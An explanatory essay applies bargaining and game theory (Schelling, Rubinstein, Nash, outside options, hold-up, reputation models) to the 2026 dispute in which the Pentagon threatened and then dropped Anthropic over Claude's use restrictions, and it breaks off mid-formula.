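# Credibility of self-harming threats in bargaining between governments and frontier AI labs

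## Threats that hurt the one who makes them

A government that relies on a single company's AI model would hurt itself by carrying out a threat to stop using it. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was about to make this threat to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, a defense official said the only reason the two sides were still talking was that "we need them and we need them now". A supplier seems to have little reason to fear losing a customer that admits it needs the product so urgently.

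Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that develop the most capable AI models. Its main American rivals are OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. At the time of the dispute, Anthropic's Claude was the only model in the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement, and these refusals became known as its red lines. The Pentagon wanted a contract term allowing all lawful uses, so that only the law would limit what it did with Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a Tuesday and gave the company until Friday evening to accept.

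### Threats, warnings and promises

Much of the vocabulary for such situations comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) characterizes a threat as announcing that one will respond to the other side's misbehavior with an act one "would manifestly prefer not to do" when the time comes. He distinguishes this from a warning, which only points out what the speaker would have good reason to do anyway. For example, a householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat.

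In everyday speech, a "threat" may or may not hurt the one who carries it out. *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes by the political scientist Slantchev (2014), also uses the word broadly, for any pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes. This broad sense is more convenient because the target often cannot tell at first which kind of threat it faces. Schelling's narrower case is here called a *self-harming threat*, one that leaves the threatener worse off if it carries the threat out than if it drops it, leaving aside any effect on later bargains. A government that drops one supplier may find the next one more pliable, and that may be an excellent reason to go ahead. But counting that gain in the definition would remove the question of why a target should believe a threat that hurts the threatener.

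A promise commits its maker to benefit the other side if it complies. Slantchev points out that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. Most threats need an accompanying promise, since the target gains nothing by complying if it will be punished anyway. In one of Schelling's examples, a robber with six bullets holds up twenty men. They can make him surrender by threatening to rush him, but they may also have to convince him that they will spare his life afterwards.

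A buyer who dislikes the terms and leaves for its outside option, the best it can get elsewhere, is not making a threat, because it is not trying to change anyone's mind. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that; Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called the choice of contractors "the Department's prerogative". Anthropic's refusal was not a threat either. A threat, as Schelling puts it, fixes a course of reaction, but Anthropic said what it would do whatever the Pentagon did.

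Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to change its terms, which Slantchev calls compellence. Deterrence aims to stop an opponent from doing something new, and a deterrent threat can stand for decades without either side acting. A compellent threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can stall until the demand no longer matters. The Friday deadline also meant that Anthropic had to answer first, and the Pentagon then had to decide whether to carry out its threat.

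### Reasoning back from the last move

A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out after the target refuses. Game theorists check this using backward induction, which starts from the last decision. They work out what the threatener would prefer to do once the target has refused, and then what the target would choose, knowing that.

A small game with invented numbers shows how such a threat works. A government buys an AI model from a lab that restricts some uses, and the government wants those restrictions removed.

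| Outcome | Worth to the government |
|---|---|
| The lab gives way and supplies the model without restrictions | 100 |
| The lab goes on supplying the model with restrictions | 80 |
| The government drops the lab and switches to another supplier | 40 |

The 40 already accounts for the switching cost, which is the money and time needed to replace a supplier and the capability lost in doing so. The government moves first, demanding the unrestricted model and threatening to drop the lab. The lab agrees or refuses. If it refuses, the government either drops the lab or carries on as before.

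Once the lab has refused, the government can no longer get 100. It must choose between renewing the contract, which is worth 80 to it, and carrying out the threat, which is worth 40. If it cares only about this bargain, it will renew. The lab can predict this, so in a single encounter it should expect the threat to be a bluff, refuse, and keep both the contract and the restrictions.

A government that badly wants the restrictions gone has more reason to threaten to drop the lab, but it is no more likely to carry out the threat. By the time it makes that decision, dropping the lab can no longer win the 20 points it hoped to gain. The lab also can't infer much from the threat itself, since in this game a failed bluff leaves the government with the same 80 points it had before.

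The government's statement that it would leave is a threat because a rival's model is worth only 40 to it after the trouble of switching. If that figure were 90, the government would do better to leave than to accept the restrictions, and the same statement would be a warning.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling rejected the common intuition that it can't, which he found in the game theory of his time under the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". Slantchev gives a worked counterexample to that intuition, a stylized Cuban missile crisis. The United States blockades Cuba, and the Soviet Union must decide whether to run the blockade. If it does, the Americans can fight, in which case they lose 10 and the Soviets lose 5, or back down and lose 15. If the Soviets leave the blockade alone, they lose 2. The Americans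 would fight, since losing 10 is better than losing 15. The Soviets foresee this and leave the blockade alone, since losing 2 is better than losing 5. The threat succeeds although the war would hurt the Americans twice as much as the Soviets. Each side compares only its own outcomes, and considers the other side's losses only to predict what it will do.

The missile example also shows that a threat can be terrible to carry out without being self-harming. In Slantchev's numbers, war would be terrible for the Americans, but it is the lesser evil when they have to decide, so their threat to fight is credible. In the supplier game, the government has a comfortable alternative to carrying out its threat, because it can keep using a model it likes.

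A credible threat can still fail, because a lab that would rather lose the contract than give up its restrictions will refuse even if it fully believes the threat. Amodei took roughly this position in his statement, saying that Anthropic would not agree and that, if the Pentagon chose to leave, the company would help it move to another provider.

Schelling's example of foreign aid is similar to the supplier case. Cutting off aid altogether may be "so obviously painful to both sides" that the recipient does not take the prospect seriously. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that some threats "are bound to look like bluffs", and a threat to drop the only supplier able to do a job seems to be one of them.

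Yet the Pentagon carried out its threat. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Claude. Either the game's assumptions about the Pentagon's preferences are wrong, or the Pentagon had a reason to go ahead from outside the single encounter, such as concern for its reputation or earlier steps that had made it hard to back down.

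The evidence on preferences is mixed. The official who said "we need them" clearly valued Claude with restrictions well above no Claude. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. That would put the 80 close to the 100, though Anthropic had an interest in saying so. But Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions. Someone who feels strongly enough about that might value a restricted Claude at 30, and for him dropping it would involve no self-harm. An outsider has no good way to tell such a preference from a bargaining pose before the deadline passes.

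### Ending, punishing and compelling

According to Axios, Hegseth said at the meeting that the Pentagon would either cut ties with Anthropic and declare it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act. These three measures would hurt the government in different ways.

In the game, the government's measure is to end the contract. The lab loses that customer's money but keeps its other business, while the government loses the model. How much this harms the government depends on the replacements, which looked weak in February. xAI had just signed a contract to bring its Grok model into classified settings, but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. One of Axios' sources thought Claude was ahead of its rivals in several military applications, including offensive cyber operations. A government can reduce the harm by leaving slowly. The legal publication Lawfare noted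 that when Hegseth acted, his order had Anthropic keep serving the military for a six-month transition period.

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that bars a supplier's products from military systems and from contractors' work on them, so the supplier loses business with companies outside the dispute as well as its own contract. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts this with winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, which the Pentagon could have done instead. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government went further and banned defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

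Punishment on this scale would also hurt the government. Contractors would have to certify that they do not use Claude, and those that relied on it would presumably work more slowly or charge more. Just before the deadline, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) pointed to the risk of a massive legal fight and of damage to the Pentagon's own efforts to adopt AI. In the game, punishment might lower the government's payoff from 40 to 30. The threat would then frighten the lab more, but the government would have even less reason to carry it out. Schelling held that a threat is too large only if its size interferes with its credibility, and this may be such a case. But if nearly all the damage falls on the lab and on contractors, and officials do not feel it, the government's payoff stays close to 40 and it can put more pressure on the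 lab with almost no harm to itself.

Compelling the lab to supply its model is different because the government keeps the model. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize contracts for national defense, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government used the act during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more vaccines and ventilators. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea this time was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards.

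The government would be trying to get the payoff of 100 without the lab's consent. Compulsion is therefore self-harming only if it reduces that payoff by more than 20, leaving the government with less than the 80 it already has. The loss might well be that large. According to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, a company can object that it does not already make the product in question or that the terms are unreasonable, and a legal researcher quoted there expected litigation if neither side backed down. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought the legal answer depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side.

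The threat also had a political downside. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) that using the act against American companies would shatter the bipartisan consensus behind it. The lab's own staff would also have to build the model without safeguards, and they might do so with little enthusiasm.

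Amodei called the designation and the Defense Production Act threat "inherently contradictory", since one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to national security. These descriptions do conflict, but the threats were not strictly inconsistent, because Hegseth proposed to carry out only one of them. The Pentagon's more practical problem was that the more it needed Claude, the more reason it had to compel Anthropic and the less reason it had to drop it. Every official who stressed that need therefore made the threat to compel Anthropic more believable and the threat to drop it less believable.

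### When labs make the threat

Labs have also made such threats to governments, usually by talking of leaving. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the European Union's draft AI Act, but that if it could not, "we will cease operations" in Europe. The European commissioner Thierry Breton replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Two days after his first statement, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

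The Decoder (2023), a technology news site, observed that the remark could be read as a threat or a warning, and doubted that OpenAI had ever meant to leave a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. If OpenAI could not have met the rules, leaving was the only lawful course and Altman was giving a factual warning. If it could have met them at some expense, he was making a threat that would have hurt the company more than complying. OpenAI's quick retreat fits a threat better.

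A lab's threat to leave the United States is also weak because the government could stop it from leaving. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the president could block the export of a lab's chips and freeze the transactions needed for a move, both without asking Congress. A lab that abandoned its American assets and left anyway would lose most of its computing power, its American banks and investors, and probably its place at the frontier. No frontier lab has tried to leave, so the argument rests on existing legal powers and a guess about whether the government would use them.

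Leaving a single state is much easier than leaving the country. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that the company's leaders considered moving if the state obstructed its conversion to a for-profit business, although a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans. A lab that moved to Texas would keep its chips, banks and investors, and California has no export controls to stop it.

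## When the power to drop a supplier changes the bargain

The supplier game allowed one demand and one answer, but negotiators can usually make counteroffers. A lab that refuses to remove its restrictions might still narrow them or cut its price, so a threat could improve the government's terms even if it doesn't win the full demand. Whether the terms improve depends on what leaving is worth to the government and whether the government can bind itself to leave.

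Suppose the two sides have 100 units to divide, in money or anything else they can trade off, and each knows what every outcome is worth to the other.

### Offers and counteroffers

The standard model of haggling comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. A player who refuses a proposal makes the next one a round later. There is no final round to reason back from. The players have a motive to agree because they lose something by delaying.

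Suppose anything received a round later is worth only 90 percent as much. Let x be the share a player expects when proposing. The other player can refuse, propose in the next round and expect x then, which is worth 0.9x now. So the proposer must offer 0.9x and has no reason to offer more. The shares add up to 100, so x + 0.9x = 100 and x is about 52.6. The first proposer gets 52.6, the other gets 47.4, and they agree at once.

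If two players are equally patient and each round of delay leaves only a fraction δ of the value, the player who makes the first offer gets 100/(1 + δ). As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1, so the advantage of going first disappears and the players split the 100 evenly.

This derivation assumed that a proposer can always expect the same x. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the field, gives a proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton that this must be true. The proof covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither player plans a move that would be against its interest when the time came. Let M be the most that a proposer gets in any of these equilibria, and m the least. A responder who refuses can get at most M a round later, and so accepts anything above δM now. That guarantees the proposer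 at least 100 − δM. A responder also never accepts less than δm, so the proposer gets at most 100 − δm. Hence m ≥ 100 − δM and M ≤ 100 − δm, and substituting each into the other shows that both m and M equal 100/(1 + δ).

In this model, the more patient side gets the larger share. When rounds are short, each side's share is proportional to the rate at which delay hurts the other side. If delay reduces the value of a deal by 20 percent a year for the government and 10 percent for the lab, the lab gets two thirds. The defense official who stressed how urgently the Pentagon needed Anthropic was admitting to impatience. But the Pentagon already had Claude and kept using it during the talks. In bargaining over wages during a strike, as Binmore and colleagues point out, the relevant fallback is what each side receives while the strike lasts. By that reasoning, the Pentagon lost only the difference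 in value between a restricted Claude and an unrestricted one while the talks continued, which may have been small.

The even split also depends on how delay reduces each player's payoff. Rubinstein showed that if each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, a first proposer who loses less per round than the other player gets the whole pie. So 50-50 is a poor forecast for any real negotiation, but a useful baseline for seeing the effect of an alternative supplier.

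### Why a poor alternative buys nothing

If the government now has an outside option worth 40, it gets the 40 only by leaving the talks, and then it gets nothing from the lab. Giving the government its 40 first and then half of the remaining 60, for a total of 70, would be right if it collected the 40 while the talks went on. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, call this calculation a naive treatment of outside options.

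Suppose the lab offers 50 and the government says it will leave unless it gets 70. If leaving would get it only 40, the government is better off accepting 50. The lab knows this, so the split stays at 50-50. If its outside option were instead worth 60, the government would leave rather than accept 50. The lab would then have to offer 60 to keep the customer, but it would have no reason to offer more.

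| Government's outside option | Share if it gets the option plus half the rest | Share if it can only threaten to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

Economists call the pattern in the last column the outside option principle. An option has no effect unless it beats what its holder would get anyway, and if it does, the holder gets exactly what the option is worth. The prediction also did well in the paper's laboratory test. If the government's option is worth 60 and the lab's is worth 50, no division of 100 can satisfy both, and they part without either making a self-harming threat.

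Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, clarify when the more generous rule applies. They compare a model in which players dislike waiting with one in which each refusal carries some risk that the talks collapse. As the dislike of waiting and the risk of collapse become small, both models lead to the solution John Nash proposed in 1950, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. If the parties are dividing money, they split the gains equally. The fallback is what the parties get during an impasse or after an involuntary breakdown. A rival supplier that the government could choose to turn to is not part of this fallback and only sets a floor under the government's share.

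The principle depends on when a party can leave. In the usual version, a party can leave only after hearing an offer from the other side, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. The survey describes a variant by Shaked, modeled on fast deals over the telephone, in which a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. That variant has several equilibria, and in some of them the other side believes the claim that an offer is final. Hegseth's Friday deadline looks more like the telephone version, provided that the Pentagon would not have listened to another offer on Friday evening.

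The value of the option may not be fixed either, since the government has to bargain with the rival too. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies a seller who can approach either of two buyers, and the same reasoning applies to a buyer with two possible suppliers. Suppose a deal with the better supplier creates 100 units of value and a deal with the other creates 60. If nobody's behavior depends on earlier rounds and the players are patient, the government deals with the better supplier and gets 60, as the principle predicts. The government might get anything from 50 to 100 if behavior can depend on earlier rounds.

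The low outcomes arise when everyone expects the government to return to whichever lab it has just quarreled with, because that lab then risks little by refusing. In the high outcomes, the better lab accepts poor terms because refusing would send the government into long, fruitless talks with the rival and delay any deal. Abreu and Manea show that the principle holds again once extreme versions of both patterns are ruled out. Still, the first pattern seems a real danger for a government buyer. If the Pentagon habitually returned to the same contractor after every dispute, having a good rival available would do little to improve its terms.

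### Threats that bind

Nash took a different approach in a later paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party begins by announcing what it will do if the talks fail, and Nash assumes that it cannot go back on this. The two sides then bargain with the threatened outcomes as their fallbacks. The game theorist John Harsanyi explained at a Nobel seminar that players in this kind of game can make "irrevocable threats" (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*).

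Let S be the total to divide, and let d1 and d2 be what the two parties get if the talks fail. Each receives its fallback plus half of what agreement adds, so the first party's share is

d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = (S + d1 − d2)/2.

Without threats, both fallbacks are zero and the split is 50-50. If the first party commits to an action that would make it lose 10 and the other party lose 30 if there is no deal, its share becomes (100 − 10 + 30)/2 = 60. It gains 10 from the threat and never has to carry it out.

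Only the difference in damage matters here. A threat that would hurt each side by 30 does not change the split, and one that would hurt the threatener by 30 and the target by 10 backfires, leaving the threatener with 40. This result resembles the intuition Schelling rejected, that a threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. The results differ because the Soviets in the missile example could only run the blockade or leave it alone, while Nash's parties are still negotiating the terms, and whoever would suffer more from a breakdown has to accept a smaller share to avoid it.

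Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, extend Nash's solution to any number of players and calculate what the power to spoil is worth. In one of their examples, a large population can produce nothing without a single regulator's approval, and the regulator's position is worth a quarter of the total output. If wrongly withholding approval would cost the regulator a fraction c of the lost output, that value is multiplied by (1 − c)², so it falls to a sixteenth of the output when c is one half. In these models, self-harm makes a binding threat much weaker but not worthless.

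If the threatener is not bound to follow through, the threat that costs 10 and 30 fails like the bluff in the supplier game, and the split returns to 50-50. The threatener's whole gain depended on the assumption that it could not change its mind. Binmore and colleagues warn in their survey that Nash's threats need "the character of conditional commitments" for his conclusions to mean anything. Like Schelling, they doubt that real bargainers can often make such commitments.

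The choice of punishment also depends on whether the government can bind itself to carry out its threat. Suppose the government and the lab would each lose 40 if the contract ended, and adding a supply chain risk designation would raise the losses to 50 for the government and 100 for the lab. A government that could bind itself should threaten the designation, which would raise its share by 25, whereas threatening only to end the contract would add nothing. If it could not bind itself, its extra loss of 10 would only make the threat less credible. Hegseth's use of the larger threat is easier to understand if he thought he could not back down.

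Two later results weaken this contrast. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the players' actions affect what both receive while they disagree, and found that there can then be many outcomes rather than Rubinstein's single one. A government that can hold back orders during talks may therefore have more influence than its outside option suggests, though the theory no longer predicts how much. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, argue that enforcing threats is also much less of a problem in dealings that go on for years under a series of contracts than in Nash's single encounter.

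In Rubinstein's model the players agree in the first round, and in Nash's they settle before any threat has to be carried out. The Pentagon did drop Claude, so these simple models must leave out something that mattered. They assume the two sides have something to divide, which may not have been true here. Anthropic did not offer to sell its red lines at any price, and the Pentagon wanted all lawful uses. If neither side would accept anything in between, the size of the outside option determines only whether they stop working together.

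### Preparing a substitute

In the supplier game, an unrestricted model was worth 100 to the government, a restricted one 80 and dropping the lab 40. These values are not shares of a sum to be divided. Suppose the 40 is the value of a rival's model, 75, less a switching cost of 35. If the rival improves its model until it is worth 95, dropping the lab is worth 60 and would still be self-harming. If the switching cost then falls to 10, dropping the lab is worth 85. The government would now rather leave than accept the restrictions, so saying it will leave is a warning rather than a self-harming threat.

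A lab that knows these numbers can keep refusing while the value of leaving rises from 40 to 79, but once it passes 80, the lab has to improve its terms or lose the customer. A partial concession can be enough. If leaving is worth 85, the lab can keep the contract with terms worth slightly more than 85 to the government, perhaps by relaxing one restriction or lowering its price. If the lab improves its own model as fast as its rivals improve theirs, the government's threat becomes no more credible.

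A government can speed this up by preparing a substitute, preferably before making the threat. Suppose that a rival's model would be worth 95 in place, but that switching in a hurry would lose 35 of that, mostly because the military would work for months without a good model. If the government threatens first, leaving is worth only 60, and the lab can refuse. Suppose instead that it first spends 10 on clearing the rival's model for classified networks and running it alongside the lab's, so that it can later switch without further loss. When the government has to decide, leaving is then worth 95, and the lab must offer terms worth at least that much to keep the contract. The government ends up with at least 85 after paying for the preparation, compared with 80 if it had done nothing.

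Preparation works partly because switching is cheaper while the old model is still running, and partly because money already spent no longer counts against leaving. The second effect can make a threat credible without making it profitable. If the rival's model were worth only 85, spending the same 10 on preparation would still make the threat credible. But if the lab responded with terms worth 85, the government would end up with 75 after subtracting the 10, which is 5 less than if it had not prepared. It would also end up with 75 if the lab refused on principle, because it would now prefer to leave. Preparing a substitute is therefore a poor way to bluff a lab that won't concede, since the government would then leave when it would otherwise have dropped the threat.

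A substitute is easier to justify if it is useful for other reasons. It protects the government if a supplier fails, and it improves the government's bargaining position with every lab. The government can also set several suppliers against one another. In Abreu and Manea (2024), *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, a seller who could serve every buyer may do better by committing to exclude one of them without fixing in advance which one, and the same holds for a buyer facing several sellers. For example, a government that could contract with four labs could announce that it will sign only three.

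Governments face a similar choice when they mobilize troops. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that mobilizing can convince an opponent of a government's intentions, but because it is expensive, leaders may decide that it is easier to settle the matter by force. Officials who have paid for a substitute may likewise lose interest in a deal. In February 2026 the Pentagon was only partly prepared to switch, because Grok was still unproven as a replacement.

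### Who is exposed after the investment

A party's outside option can also get worse because of what it has invested in the relationship. Before a contract, a buyer and a supplier may each have many competing partners to choose from. Once the work is under way, each may have only one realistic partner, which invites the opportunism that the economist Oliver Williamson described. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) works through an example with a printing press.

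The owner of a printing press rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 and paying off the investment costs $4,000, so the owner breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can plead hard times and insist on paying little more than $3,500. The owner accepts because no one else would pay more, and loses almost $2,000 a day. If there were no second publisher, the owner's only alternative would be to move the press, which would then earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The first publisher could then push the rent down to about $2,500, enough to cover the running costs and match that $1,000. This is a hold-up, a demand for new terms after the other side has made investments it cannot recover.

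The press owner can do the same to the publisher. A newspaper loses a great deal if it misses a day's printing, so the owner can invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues call the owner's threat to pull out the press credible, even though it would be illegal, because it would cost the publisher so much. That cost explains why the publisher would fear the threat, but whether the owner would have reason to carry it out depends on what pulling out would cost the owner. A worried publisher may keep standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth the price, much as a government might pay for a second model. It may also buy its own press, as newspapers generally do. Book publishers generally do not, because they are in less of a hurry.

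The best-known account of hold-up by governments is Raymond Vernon's 1971 theory of the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how it works. A mining company can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the mine must offer good terms. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it. Local firms learn the business, the profits begin to look excessive, and the government raises taxes or seizes the mine.

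The theory fits the nationalizations of the early 1970s, but even then companies could protect themselves. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. The theory fits manufacturing less well, especially in high technology, where a firm's knowledge is hard to copy and the government keeps wanting the next product. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest when foreign companies were trying to get in. The companies gained bargaining power once they were part of the economy and had close ties to local suppliers.

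A frontier lab that supplies classified systems resembles the car companies more than the mine. Its largest investment is the model, which it can sell to other customers. It cannot recover what it spent on adapting the model to classified networks and on hiring and clearing staff for that work. The government has trained its people and built its procedures around the model. It also depends on the lab for improvements, so even if it could keep running the current version, that version would soon fall behind. The government is therefore more exposed than the lab, at least until its staff have learned enough from one model to set up another quickly.

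The Pentagon demanded new terms, though this reasoning would lead one to expect the lab to ask for more. Anthropic could have tried to use the prospect of a sudden withdrawal to get a higher price or tighter restrictions. Instead, Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider, which lowered the switching cost and gave away much of the company's power to hold the Pentagon up. Hegseth may have been worried about a future hold-up, since objecting to a company's control over military operations makes most sense if the company might one day use it.

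The Pentagon could make demands from this weak position because the government is more than a customer. A publisher renting a press can refuse to pay, but it cannot tell other publishers to stop renting from the same owner. The government can do roughly that to a lab by designating it a supply chain risk, which threatens sales unrelated to the lab's investment in military work. Anthropic could not have avoided this exposure by keeping its classified business small, because the exposure grows with every defense contractor that uses Claude.

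Foreign investors now have some protection against such pressure. According to *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain*, international investment agreements shield them from being forced to renegotiate contracts. An American lab in a dispute with its own government has no such agreement and must rely on its contract and the American courts.

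## How a costly threat becomes credible

Once the lab refuses in the supplier game, the government can renew the contract, which is worth 80 to it, or drop the lab, which is worth 40. The government has reason to carry out its threat only if something else makes up the difference of 40. Economists and political scientists have suggested several things that could do so, mostly while studying price wars, strikes and nuclear crises. Each leaves different evidence, so a lab has some chance of working out which one it faces.

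### Making an example of one supplier

A government that drops one lab may find the next one easier to deal with. Suppose it will negotiate with a series of other suppliers, and that all of them will give up their restrictions if it carries out its threat now, while none will if it backs down. Each concession is worth 20 to the government, the difference between 100 and 80. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit received one contract later. The later concessions are then worth

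20d + 20d² + 20d³ + … = 20d/(1 − d).

At d = 0.8 this comes to 80, so losing 40 now is worthwhile. At d = 0.5 it comes to 20, so the government should back down. The break-even point is d = 2/3.

The discount factor d depends on the official's chance of staying in office as well as on patience. An official who discounts the next contract by 10 percent and has a 70 percent chance of still being in office to negotiate it has a d of 0.63, slightly too low for the threat to be credible. The number of later suppliers also matters. At d = 0.8, three later concessions are worth 39, which is not quite enough, so the government needs a fourth. Some suppliers would have conceded anyway, and others never will. Even with an endless series of suppliers and d = 0.8, the example set by carrying out the threat has to raise each one's chance of conceding by more than 50 percentage points.

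All this assumes that later suppliers would draw a lesson from what happened to the first. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) that this assumption is hard to justify. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in each town in turn a local competitor decides whether to open. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The chain gains from a price war only if it scares off later competitors. In the last town there are none left, so the chain will share the market and the competitor will open. In the next-to-last town, the chain knows that a price war can't affect what happens in the last one, so it shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Even a long record of price wars would not help, because each new competitor expects the chain to do whatever is in its interest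 from then on.

Selten did not expect well-informed people to behave like this, and thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain their actual behavior. A simpler solution is to assume that nobody knows which competitor will be the last. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that a chain facing an endless series of competitors can credibly threaten all of them. It also shows that this is only one of many equilibria, so a discount factor above 2/3 makes a reputation possible but does not guarantee it.

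Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the chain's threat of a price war can be credible even when everyone knows where the series ends. Even a very slight suspicion among competitors that the chain enjoys price wars can be enough. A chain that hates price wars can then profit from behaving as if it enjoyed them.

Suppose each lab would lose as much from being punished as it would gain from refusing successfully, so it refuses only if it thinks the chance of punishment is below one half. Suppose also that the labs see one chance in a thousand that the government is tough, meaning that it would rather punish than back down. If a lab refuses and the government punishes it, the next lab raises its estimate of the chance that the government is tough. A tough government was certain to punish, while the labs had put the overall chance of punishment below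 one half, so by Bayes' rule this estimate at least doubles. Ten doublings would take it from one in a thousand to more than one, which is impossible. So no more than about ten labs can ever be tempted to refuse, and in equilibrium these are the last ones in line. With more than ten labs still to come, even an ordinary government would protect its reputation by punishing any refusal, so the labs give in. If the labs initially put the chance of toughness at one in ten, only the last three are tempted.

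In Kreps and Wilson's model, an ordinary chain gives way to the first challenger if its discount factor is below 1/(1 + a), where a is the gain from deterring one challenge divided by the cost of one fight. In the supplier game a is 20/40, which gives the same break-even point of 2/3 as before.

Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that the chain can still deter competitors even if they all know it dislikes price wars, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. By the same logic, a government's threat could work even if every frontier lab privately considered it a bluff, as long as each was unsure whether the others did.

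An observer would usually see very little punishment, because the labs give in and the government has nobody to punish. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, as the competitors' doubts about the chain become very small, the chance that a price war would deter them stays well above zero, while the chance that one breaks out falls to zero. A case in which a government does drop an indispensable supplier is therefore somewhat hard to explain with this theory. The obvious explanation is that some targets refuse even when sure of punishment. Milgrom and Roberts allow for such competitors, and Anthropic may have been such a supplier.

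When punishments do occur, they should come early. *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020), a survey of the economics of strikes, concludes that unions and firms would fight for reputation mainly at the start of their relationship. The Pentagon made its demand while Claude was still the only model in its classified systems and the terms for most other labs were presumably still open. That timing fits the reputation theory, but it would also fit if an official simply objected to the restrictions as soon as he noticed them.

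It is hard to find good evidence that anyone has carried out a threat in order to build a reputation. Milgrom and Roberts mention the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut new rivals in the early twentieth century, but admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later entrants. Slantchev adds that a reputation has to carry over into related areas. A rival lab might decide that the Pentagon dropped Anthropic because Hegseth disliked its executives, and so learn little about how the Pentagon would treat a quieter company.

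### Outlasting the other side

The first lab may also give in if the government holds out for long enough. Each side then has a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson compare this to a game of chicken, in which neither wants to be the first to show weakness and both may lose money for some time.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, build a theory of bargaining on this idea. Each side has a small probability of being stubborn, meaning that it will never accept less than its opening demand. A flexible side can pretend to be stubborn, but once it drops the pretense it has to accept the other's demand. The sides therefore don't compromise, and each decides only how long to hold out. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, found that people do imitate stubborn opponents in the laboratory.

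Suppose the government and the lab have 100 units to divide and each demands 60. Whoever gives in gets 40. Each month of delay reduces the value of a deal to each side by 5 percent. If the government waits a month instead of giving in, it loses 5 percent of 40, which is 2. If the lab gives in during that month, the government gains 20 because it gets 60 instead of 40. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the lab's chance of giving in is at least 2/20, or 10 percent a month. In equilibrium, that chance is exactly 10 percent. If it were lower, a flexible government would give in at once. If it were higher, the government would certainly wait, and a flexible lab would have no reason to put off giving in.

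In general, the lab's rate of concession is

r(1 − L)/(G + L − 1),

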